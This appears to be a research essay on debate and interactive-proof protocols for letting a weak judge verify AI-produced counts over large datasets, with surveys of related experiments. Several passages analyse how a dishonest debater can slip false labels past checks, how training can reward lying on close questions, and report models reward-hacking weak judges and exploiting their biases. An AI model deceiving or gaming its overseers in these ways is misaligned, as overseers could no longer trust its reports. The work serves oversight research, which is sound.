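| At most 2.5%, two levels of 1,024 parts | 256 and about 334 | 12 | about 1 in 86,000 |
| At most 2.5%, one level | 196 | 5,243 | 1 in 196 |

For the exact count, the shape of the tree makes no difference, because a tree with fewer levels has a higher ρ at each level. So when there are many levels, a low ρ at every split doesn't show that an argument is robust. If the margin makes a claim easy to check, Alice should put all the records into one split and let software add up her labels. She can do this for a million conversations, but for the 2^200 possible prompts of 25 characters she would need several levels, with enough slack at each.

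### Whether it is reasonable to reject close results

The limit on ρ also rules out some true claims. With a limit of 200, Alice can defend "at most 2.5 percent" only if she labels no more than about 2.01 percent of the conversations as harmful. She can defend "more than 2.5 percent" if she labels about 2.51 percent or more as harmful. If the true share is 2.3 percent, she cannot show that the company may keep its system, even though she is right. Raising the limit to 1,000 would let her defend shares up to about 2.4 percent, but would require about 3,000 item judgements. Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between admitting sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

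They consider the restriction natural because they are suspicious of fragile arguments built on fuzzy human judgements. Chen and colleagues similarly argue for their own condition that, because people make mistakes, a result that changes with a few of their answers does not mean much. The argument is convincing for the company's data. A judge who misreads 1 percent of the harmless conversations makes about 10,000 errors, while the margin at a share of 2.49 percent is 105. In the example with the papers, misreading one of 50 supporting papers is enough to overturn the majority, and there is a 39 percent chance that the judge misreads at least one if each verdict has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. With 66 supporting papers, she would have to misread 17 of them, which practically never happens.

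Chen and colleagues suggest making judgements more robust by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. These methods lead to fewer mistakes, but they cannot widen the gap between 2.49 and 2.5 percent.

The case for the restriction is weaker when the individual verdicts are exact. A single vote can legitimately decide an election, and a mathematical proof is valid only if every step is valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems either depend precisely on every part or rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then give machine-checkable proofs for the precise parts and debate the rest. A count in one step already follows this pattern, since software does the exact addition and people judge only the labels.

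We don't know whether most other questions can be split this way, and Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) leave open in *Prover-Estimator Debate* whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments on their post, Beth Barnes points out that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly a search through the tree produces evidence about who is dishonest. By that standard, ρ^d is the right quantity because it measures how many searches are necessary.

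Barnes also hopes for a protocol that takes account of what the debaters know. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell which lemma is false in a proof about prime numbers, even if the proof is long and fragile, but they cannot do this in an obfuscated argument about factors. The rule of Li and colleagues treats the two alike if they have the same structure, so it may reject an honest argument in which Bob could easily have found any error.

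The rules also give Alice an incentive to lie when a question has no stable argument. Suppose the true share is 2.49 percent and the limit is 200. If Alice says "at most 2.5 percent" and labels the conversations correctly, ρ is 9,738 and she loses every debate. If she falsely says "more than 2.5 percent" and labels 2.6 percent as harmful, ρ is only 26. About 1,150 of her 27,263 "harmful" labels are then false, so a random draw exposes her in only 4 percent of debates. Repeating the debate would catch her more often, but she would still lose every time she answered honestly.

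The theorem still holds, because it guarantees a win for an honest Alice only when she has an argument within the limit. But if developers trained her on many close questions, they would reward her for lying about them. They could leave these questions out of the training data, though they would need to know in advance which ones are close. Or they could allow a third answer, "too close to call", with a reward low enough that she does not also give it for questions she could settle.

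## Protocols with one prover, and comparing two averages with two

In Li and colleagues' protocol, a short script can play Bob, so only Alice needs to be a capable AI system. Cryptographers have long studied interactive proofs, in which one powerful and possibly dishonest prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. One of these proofs, for exact sums, is about as short as a halving debate. It works if a formula generates the numbers in the sum, but not if they are human verdicts.

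### An exact sum with one prover

The protocol is called sum-check, and Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced it in 1990. Each round halves the table of numbers. In a halving debate Bob picks one of the halves, but here the verifier blends the two with a random number r. An entry a in the first half and the entry b at the same place in the second half become the single entry

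(1 − r)a + rb.

If Alice has stated the sums A and B for the two halves, the blended table must add up to (1 − r)A + rB. She has to defend this sum in the next round.

In this example, eight conversations have the verdicts 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Two are harmful, but Alice claims that only one is. The true sums are in brackets.

| Table | Alice's sums for the halves | r | Blended table | Sum Alice must defend next |
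|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 (1) and 0 (1) | 3 | 0, −2, 3, 0 | −2 (1) |
| 0, −2, 3, 0 | −2 (−2) and 0 (3) | 5 | 15, 8 | 8 (23) |
| 15, 8 | 0 (15) and 8 (8) | 2 | 1 | 16 (1) |

After three rounds a single number remains. Alice is committed to 16, the verifier works it out herself and gets 1, and Alice loses.

Suppose Alice's sums for the halves are wrong by e₁ and e₂. The blended sum is then wrong by (1 − r)e₁ + re₂. Unless both errors are zero, this equals zero for at most one value of r, and Alice escapes detection only if the verifier draws that value. In practice, computers keep the numbers small by storing only remainders after division by a large prime. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance that she escapes at least once in 20 rounds is below 1 in 10¹⁷. A Bob who instead picks halves by tossing a coin usually misses an error.

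The drawback is the last number. In the example, with v₁ to v₈ for the eight verdicts, it equals

−8v₁ + 16v₂ + 10v₃ − 20v₄ + 12v₅ − 24v₆ − 15v₇ + 30v₈.

The verifier needs all eight verdicts to calculate it, and she would need all 1,048,576 for the company's dataset. Her computer could use labels published by Alice instead, but that would only confirm that Alice added up her own labels correctly.

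Sum-check saves the verifier work when a short formula produces the entries. She replaces "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions match the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but she can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as 3 or 5, so she can compute the last number from the formula without knowing the entries. Alice has to send a few more numbers per round because the formula is more complicated than a blend. A single prover can use this method to prove how many primes a range contains, although every intermediate step of the primality test adds a round. Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can settle.

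### Human judgement as an oracle

A judge can say whether conversation 2 is harmful and whether conversation 7 is, but she can't judge 16 times conversation 2 minus 15 times conversation 7. This is the practical reason for modelling her as an oracle. Chen and colleagues also use oracles to model databases such as the web. They cite the view of the Alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute that a result about interactive proofs must "relativise" to be relevant to AI safety. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers are.

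Shamir's theorem fails this test, but the corresponding theorem about debate passes because the debaters lead the judge to an ordinary question and the proof works for any answer she might give. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, as an exact count does, the verifier has to check nearly all of them.

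The oracle model is useful because a protocol proved for every oracle requires no theory of how people think, but it ignores regularities that might help. The impossibility proof uses an oracle with random answers, while a real judge treats similar conversations alike and a model can predict most of her verdicts. *Affine Relativization* notes that Shamir's theorem does hold if everyone can also query an algebraic extension of the oracle. It also warns that two theorems that seem to use the same proof technique can differ in which kinds of oracle they hold for, and that it is unclear what to conclude from this. So a protocol's failure for some oracles is a reason to doubt that it will work with people, but doesn't prove that it won't.

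An algebraic extension can also make a fragile argument look robust. In a comment on prover-estimator debate, Irving says that an argument must be stable and compact, and that Alice must know how to answer the claims in it. He points out that without the last requirement, debaters could do "silly things" such as extending their problem over a finite field, the kind of number system that sum-check uses. One false label would then change almost all of the extended values, which would count as many independent pieces of evidence, so any claim would seem stable. The last requirement rules this out for a claim about all 2^200 possible prompts, because Alice cannot compute a value that depends on every one of them.

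### Spot checks for results with a margin

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues use a single prover because they doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. Irving agrees that the two must be similar. If Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot answer. If they are similar and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her context, Irving thinks she should be unable to hide things from Bob.

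But similar models may share blind spots. If neither recognises a coded request for a weapon, Bob will not dispute Alice's false label for it. A judge who reads conversations at random can still find such errors if they are common enough.

The main protocols of Chen and colleagues are for ε-robust computations, whose results survive changes to a fraction ε of the human answers. The simplest of them has four steps:

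1. Alice runs the whole computation, records every question to the judge with its answer, and publishes the root of a hash tree over this list.
2. She gives a short cryptographic proof that she knows a list with this root, and that the computation reaches the claimed result with the answers in it.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random places in the list, and Alice reveals those entries.
4. A computer checks the entries against the root, and the judge answers the same questions herself. One mismatch is enough to reject Alice's claim.

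If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the probability that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 13.5 percent. After allowing for the cryptography, Chen and colleagues guarantee that a false claim fails at least half the time. The verifier can reduce the remaining risk by checking more entries.

They do not work through a mean, but their condition is easy to apply to one. Their definition requires a computation to be robust for every possible input. The question "Are more than 2.5 percent harmful?" does not meet this requirement, because in a dataset with exactly 26,214 harmful conversations one changed verdict reverses the answer. The company can avoid this problem by using two limits. It accepts Alice's claim only if her labels show at most 2 percent harmful, and it wants protection only against a true share above 2.5 percent. Whenever the true share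 is above 2.5 percent, at least half a percent of the labels in any set the company would accept must be false, which is all the security proof needs.

With ε = 0.005, the protocol uses 400 item judgements. To reduce the risk of a miss to 5 percent, the judge must make 598, as many as in a random check of stated labels. As with the limit on ρ, an honest Alice cannot defend a true share just below 2.5 percent.

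The cryptography therefore doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read here. It also requires more data, since 598 entries with 20 hashes of 32 bytes each take about 380 kilobytes, while a million yes-or-no labels fit into 131. The cryptography is more useful for long computations where later questions depend on earlier answers, such as the review of caffeine studies, because the judge's computer doesn't have to repeat the whole computation.

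Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. In the next table, the risk of accepting a false claim is 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers. The formulas omit constant factors, and the formula for several levels also omits logarithmic factors.

| Type of computation | Secure against | Human answers needed |
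|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | σ/ε |
| Robust, d levels of questions | any prover | σd/ε |
| Robust, any number of levels | provers with realistic computing power | 1/ε |
| Any, with an algebraic oracle | provers with realistic computing power | 1 |

With several levels, Alice could also cheat by waiting to hear which entries the verifier wants to see, then choosing among many slightly different lists that all lead to the claimed result. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having her send a checksum for each level at the start. If her list contains few enough errors, the checksums determine it.

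All of these protocols assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation, which is easy to give for a count but not for an open-ended research project. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle such projects and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### One question to an algebraic oracle

The last row of the table involves no margin, so even one false answer among millions would be caught with a single query. Alice writes the questions as values of a polynomial G and the answers as values of a polynomial F, so that G(1) is the first question and F(1) its answer. If she is honest and the oracle O is itself a polynomial of low degree, then

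F(z) = O(G(z))

for every number z in the finite field, including those that belong to no question. Alice commits to F and G and proves that the computation succeeds with these answers. The verifier then checks the equation at one random number u. If even one answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials of low degree, which can agree at only a tiny fraction of the possible numbers.

The weakness is the same as in sum-check. The oracle has to answer for G(u), which is almost never the code of a real conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, because a standard method extends any table to a low-degree polynomial. But someone trustworthy has to compute the extended values from all the entries. The company would need all 1,048,576 verdicts to do this, and it could add those up instead. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles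 that a simple machine-learning model can learn. A model that merely predicts most verdicts correctly would not be enough, because the protocol would then confirm the model's count, including its errors.

### Choosing between two models with two provers

A second prover can help a lot in comparing two averages. In *Refereed Learning*, a learner has to decide which of two models has the lower average loss, a measure of how far a model's outputs are from the truth. For example, the models might predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, researchers may have to make the proteins and image them with an electron microscope. The set of possible inputs is also enormous, with up to 2^d inputs of d bits.

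Two provers help the learner, and at least one is honest. *Refereed Learning* suggests that this assumption is less demanding than it sounds. The guarantees often seem to hold when both provers are selfish but have opposite goals, and a related protocol that rewards telling the truth is already in commercial use. If each prover wants its own favourite model to win, the setting is close to a debate.

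When a model's output is either right or wrong, the learner's choice satisfies

loss of the chosen model ≤ (1 + ε) × loss of the better model

with probability at least 1 − β. A guarantee about the ratio is valuable when both models are good, because their error rates then differ by only a tiny amount.

Suppose the company has two models that label its conversations. Model A makes 400 errors and model B makes 800, or about 0.04 and 0.08 percent. They make 100 of these errors together and disagree on 1,000 conversations, of which A gets 700 right and B 300. In a random sample of 2,600 conversations, the judge could expect about one error from A and two from B, which is too few to tell them apart. The protocol instead draws only from the disagreements:

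1. The provers find every conversation on which the models disagree. The others cannot affect the comparison, because both models are right or both are wrong.
2. Each prover states the number of disagreements and defends it in a halving debate against the other. An honest prover's number always survives and a false one never does, so the learner can rely on 1,000.
3. The learner draws a random number up to 1,000, say 637, and the provers name the 637th disagreement in a fixed order. Further halving debates confirm that 636 others come before it.
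4. She repeats the draw as often as necessary, obtains the true labels for the conversations drawn, and chooses the model with fewer errors.

The third step gives her a fair random draw from a set she has never seen in full. Since A is right on 70 percent of the disagreements, 17 draws are enough to identify it with a probability of 96 percent. She would have to draw about 17,800 conversations from the whole dataset to come across 17 disagreements. The general proof uses more draws, namely

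m = ln(1/β) / δ², with δ = ε / (4(2 + ε)).

When β = 5 percent, it takes about 430 draws to detect that one model makes more than twice as many errors as the other, and about 21,000 to detect a difference of more than 10 percent.

A halving debate about each model's errors would give an exact comparison, but the provers would need to know the true answer for every record. In this protocol they need only the two models' outputs for every record, and someone finds the true answers for the m records drawn. The difference is large if each true answer requires an experiment.

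The main result of *Refereed Learning* requires only one query to the ground truth, but it assumes that the provers can look up the truth too. The verifier can then use her query to settle their first disagreement and rely on the prover who was right. If the provers can't look up the truth, she has to obtain it for all m draws.

In the company's case, the truth is the judge's own verdict, which the provers can only predict. Relying on one query would be dangerous, because the learner would stop trusting an honest prover who mispredicted one verdict and would then accept everything else from a liar. The judge should therefore read all 17 conversations herself.

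The amount of communication grows in proportion to (1 + 1/ε²) times a polynomial in d, so the exchange stays fairly short even for a set of 2^d records.

### Losses of different sizes

If some errors cost much more than others, the number of disagreements is a poor guide to the average loss. Model B might have a single error that costs 10 million dollars, and a uniform random sample of the disagreements could easily miss it. *Refereed Learning* solves this by drawing each record with probability proportional to Δ, the distance between the two models' outputs for that record. This works because when the outputs are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

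Write a and b for the losses of models A and B on a record. For each record drawn, the learner computes A's share of the combined loss, a/(a + b). Because Δ is never larger than a + b, the expected value of this share is at most

mean(a) / mean(Δ).

Suppose B's mean loss is more than (3 + ε) times A's. Since Δ is at least b − a, mean(Δ) is more than (2 + ε) times mean(a). A's expected share is therefore below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than a half, so with enough draws the learner can tell that A is better. The guarantee is weaker than for right-or-wrong outputs, because the learner may choose a model whose loss is about three times the better model's.

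### What the second prover adds

*Refereed Learning* states that with only one prover, a learner would have to look up the true label for almost every possible input to match this accuracy. If the allowed error is a fixed amount η added to the loss, instead of a factor multiplying it, an earlier single-prover protocol cited in the paper needs about 1/η true labels that the prover has not seen. The number of true labels needed for the random check of Alice's labels grows at the same rate.

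A single prover can mislead the learner by withholding examples. Suppose models A and B disagree on only three conversations, and A is right on two of them. A prover who favours B could reveal only the third. The learner would then have to run both models on nearly the whole dataset to find the other two, whereas an honest second prover would point them out.

This advantage seems to depend on the models being black boxes. If the learner has their code, the number of disagreements is a sum whose terms can be computed from a formula, and a single prover could establish it by sum-check. The learner would need the truth only for the sampled records, though she would have to look it up herself. A second prover is therefore most useful when developers keep their models' code secret.

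The learner must also be able to choose which records to look up. If she receives only random examples with their true labels, the number she needs is proportional to 1/η, even with two provers. Until one of her examples contradicts a dishonest prover, he can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were the accurate one.

The other limit is the provers' work, because they may have to run both models on all 2^d inputs to find every disagreement. *Refereed Learning* proves that no general protocol with a guarantee about the ratio can avoid this if the models are black boxes. Even if the provers have the models' code, a fast general method would also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem for which computer scientists expect no fast algorithm. The provers can work quickly in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of the input.

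The protocol therefore can't, in general, compare two models on all 2^200 possible prompts, because no prover could finish the work. For 1,048,576 conversations the company hardly needs the protocol, since its own computers can run both models, list the 1,000 disagreements and give the judge 17 of them at random. The provers are useful for sets between these two sizes, or when they have enough computing power to run the models and the company doesn't.

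## Experiments with judges who see only part of the material

A literature search found no experiment in which a debate checks a mean or a count over a dataset. The closest match, a protocol by Li and colleagues, is purely theoretical. Neither the debates between people about physics problems nor Guan and Hou's training run involved a dataset of records. But researchers have tested several parts of such a debate separately.

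### Showing items without making claims

In a 2018 game by Irving and colleagues, two programs debated which digit an image showed. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the judge was a neural network trained on random selections of bright pixels. When the judge saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels and the lying program had to name its digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9 percent of games. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 percent of the time on random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2 percent of games.

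The liar did especially well when it passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let the programs show only bright pixels. Under that rule, an honest program couldn't refute an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke. The same rule would make it impossible to debate an image's average brightness, since every image would look bright.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of this kind of game, called feature debate. The world consists of features, such as pixels or conversations, each with a value between 0 and 1. In each round, each debater reveals the true value of one feature. After N rounds, the judge calculates the expected answer from the 2N values she has seen, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better. She calculates this correctly but doesn't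 take into account that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

This assumption is harmful when the question is about an average. Suppose the judge starts out believing that a harmful share of 2 percent and one of 3 percent are equally likely. A random draw is 1.5 times as likely to produce a harmful conversation if the share is 3 percent, so each harmful conversation that Bob shows multiplies the odds of 3 percent by 1.5. Each harmless one that Alice shows multiplies them by only 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the odds after N rounds are therefore

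(1.5 × 0.97 / 0.98)^N.

After ten rounds, the odds are about 52 to 1 in Bob's favor, so the judge is 98 percent sure that he is right. She would be just as sure if the true share of harmful conversations were 2 percent, because Bob would still have 20,972 of them to choose from.

If the true share is 2 percent, the judge's belief starts to recover only after 20,972 rounds, when Bob runs out of harmful conversations and has to fill his turns with something irrelevant while Alice goes on showing harmless ones. The odds return to even after about 829,000 rounds, when the judge has seen about four fifths of the dataset, whereas a halving debate takes 20 rounds.

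Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are always enough if the answer depends on at most N features, since an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. If the answer depends on one more feature, the result can be completely wrong. For example, a debater who truthfully says that K features all equal 1 has to reveal every one of them to prove it, and the opponent can avoid revealing any. Fewer rounds are enough for an approximate answer if some features matter much more than others, but when the answer is a share of records, every record counts equally.

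The experiments also suggest that if the result depends heavily on who moves first, the debate is probably not leading to the truth. In the MNIST game, when the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest program won 87.4 percent of the time moving first and 90.4 percent moving second. Without that requirement, it won 67.4 and 81.5 percent of the time, respectively.

The debaters in this model can't make claims about a whole set, such as "this half contains 10,372 harmful conversations". Kovařík and Carey expect that such claims would often save time. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game that allows such claims. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a photo of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can believe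 her. The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues left a formal experiment for later. Of all these games, this one is most like a halving debate, because the debaters make many claims and the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one item.

### Judges who are weaker than the debaters

Many later experiments used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. Guan and Hou also trained their models on it. The judge saw only short quotes that the experimenters had checked against the passage. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak judge directly when nothing is hidden from the judge. Part of debate's benefit when the passage is hidden may therefore come from finding the relevant quote. When the question is what share of a million conversations has some property,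 no single quote is relevant until the debaters have made claims that depend on it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested judges who could see the whole problem. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's macro-F1 score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than in a version without debate, where only the first model defended its answer. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises right and wrong answers. In these pairings, the judge also accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers.

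In the other two pairings the critic made no difference, and the judges checked less when they heard one. For example, when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, it had verified the answer in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. A judge who simply repeats what Bob says would be no use at the end of a halving debate. But she only has to read the last conversation and give her own opinion of it, so she doesn't need to hear Bob's.

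In the three successful pairings, rebuttals after the critic's first statement rarely changed the judge's verdict, which was the same with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is not evidence against the many rounds of a halving debate, because each of those rounds narrows the dispute to a smaller set.

Some of the gains in such experiments may come from extra computation. In *VeRA* (2026), a single GPT-5.2 judge wrongly accepted an average of 24.7 out of 137 incorrect answers, while a debate accepted 3. But the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, and the single judge used one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* partly rules out this explanation for its own results. On the programming tasks, hearing two models defend their own answers did not help the judge as much as hearing a critic.

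In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved difficult maths problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the reward depended on the correct answer. It also stayed near that peak, which is more important because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

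The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that the limits also kept the critic from explaining its objections fully. A halving debate wouldn't have this trade-off, since Bob only has to name a half. But training could still teach him to steer towards conversations that the judge tends to misread.

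Human judges have their own weaknesses. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people questions about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Each person guessed, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants also received the model's suggestions for what to research, but were no more accurate.

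A full debate might have helped, but Recchia and colleagues did not test one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes judges who start from a false view of a topic, and its title suggests that people can correct such a view through debate. In a debate about a dataset, a simpler precaution is to have the judge give her verdict on the last conversation before she learns Alice's label. A computer can then compare her verdict with the label.

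### Judges who can check a few facts

In a debate about a dataset, the judge can check only a few facts directly. A small 2026 experiment recreated this situation with three invented continents, each described in about a page of text. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had read the descriptions and debated 106 questions about the continents, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge had not read the descriptions but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement.

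The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one with 20 questions, which comes from 39.

| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Being able to check one or two facts made both judges worse. The larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to about 30, which is hard to explain by chance. About 60 percent of its new mistakes came from checks that wrongly contradicted a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater. The smaller judge mostly checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, saw it confirmed, and concluded that this debater was right.

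A halving debate prevents the smaller judge's mistake because the judge doesn't choose what to check, and the record she reads is always relevant to Alice's counts. But a wrong check does more damage than it did in the experiment, where the judge could still weigh the rest of the debate against a misleading answer. A single verdict decides a halving debate, so a company has more reason to have several people read the record.

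### Whether models can do the counting

Alice needs a label for every record and a correct sum. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, tested a similar ability with ten collections of short texts that belong to categories, such as positive and negative reviews. They gave a model many texts at once, without the categories, and asked questions such as which category is the most common or how many texts belong to it. If the true count is y and the model answers ŷ, it scores

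0.75^|y − ŷ|.

A count that is off by one therefore scores 0.75, and a count that is off by ten scores 0.06.

Most models scored below 50 percent on inputs of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. They could classify single texts well enough but had trouble finding the relevant texts and combining the results. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to label the texts one by one in its reasoning until it ran out of space, and in 56.3 percent of 2,400 transcripts it never gave an answer. More reasoning didn't solve the problem for other models either. Telling GPT-5-nano to think harder helped with short inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

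*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the long text outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and stores the answers. With deeper recursion, those calls can make further calls. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 on one part of OOLONG and on a harder version with questions about pairs of texts.

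| System | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | Average cost per question | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 |
| With a program, but no calls to a model | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 |
| With one level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 |
| With three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 |

The first level of recursive calls brings most of the improvement on OOLONG, and deeper recursion can backfire. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and much higher costs. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that recursive models often do worse than the model alone on inputs below 131,000 tokens. Models stronger than GPT-5 have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what debaters could do now.

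These tests also understate how accurately Alice could count because the model has to work out its own method, whereas a company could give Alice a fixed one. A script could call a model once to label each conversation and then add up the labels, so any error in Alice's count would come from the labels. Bertsch and colleagues point out that this method would in theory solve the part of their benchmark that consists of separate texts.

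Her labels would probably be less accurate than those in OOLONG, though. Bertsch and colleagues removed every text that two smaller models both misclassified, because many of these had the wrong category in the original data. A company can't remove the ambiguous conversations from its records in this way. The second part of OOLONG uses transcripts of role-playing games, in which players may discuss one event several times or revise it later. A script that counts the events in each piece of a transcript separately could count the same event twice, so a halving debate needs records with clear boundaries.

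### The missing experiment

An experiment on debates about a count could be fairly small. Suppose researchers take 16,384 (2^14) short texts that several people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. About 3 percent, or 492, are harmful. In half the debates, Alice's labels all match the human majority. In the other half, the researchers change 1, 16 or 164 of the harmful labels to harmless and have Alice defend the resulting total. They should place some of these errors at random and others on texts whose labels people disagreed about, where a dishonest Alice would prefer to hide them.

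For a rough calculation, suppose Alice publishes her labels, Bob uses a model that mislabels a random 1 percent of the texts, and the judge's verdicts are reliable. Bob compares his labels with Alice's and sends the judge to a text where they differ, but he can't tell whose label is wrong.

| Labels changed | Chance that a random check of one text finds one | Chance that Bob finds one | Random checks needed for 95 percent |
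|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1% | 50% | about 300 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 9% | about 2,800 |
| 1 | 0.006% | 0.6% | about 15,600 |

With 16 changed labels, Bob usually picks one of his own mistakes, but he and Alice differ on only about 180 texts. If the judge read these in random order, she would have a 95 percent chance of finding a changed label within about 30 judgements, instead of 2,800. The experiment would show whether real models come close to this. Their errors are not random, and if both models mislabel the same texts, Bob will miss some of Alice's false labels. But he may be able to identify which of his own labels are doubtful.

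The researchers should compare at least five ways of checking the same totals:

- The judge reads randomly chosen texts and compares her verdicts with Alice's labels.
- The judge reads randomly chosen texts on which the two models disagree.
- Alice and Bob show the judge texts of their choice, without making claims about any subset.
- Alice and Bob hold a halving debate of 14 rounds.
- Alice and Bob hold a debate of width 128, which takes two rounds.

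Experimenters should also run the halving debate with a Bob who picks halves by tossing a coin, to show how much his knowledge contributes. Some judges should see Alice's label before they read the last text and others should not, which would test whether confirmation bias affects such small decisions. Both people and weaker models should act as judges.

With about 200 debates for each version, an experiment would have a four in five chance of distinguishing a success rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent. A halving debate ends with one text, so at a minute per text a person could judge 200 debates in less than three and a half hours. The random checks would take far more reading, but the researchers can simulate them with the labels they already have.

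The main results would be how often the judge rejects false totals, how often she rejects true ones, and how many texts she reads. The experiments should also measure whether she rejects a total for the right reason, because she could reject a false total after misreading a text that Alice had labelled correctly. Researchers who know which labels they changed can identify such cases, and can also see at which step Bob lost track of the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) made this kind of check possible for longer arguments by collecting flawed solutions in which experts had marked or described the errors. They score a model separately on whether it rejects a flawed solution and whether it identifies the actual error.

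If the debaters are trained, the final test should use a larger dataset than the training did. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) does this with OOLONG, training on inputs of about 32,000 tokens and testing on inputs eight times as long. Similarly, debaters trained on 2,048 texts could be tested on all 16,384. This adds three rounds to a halving debate, but the judge still reads only one text.
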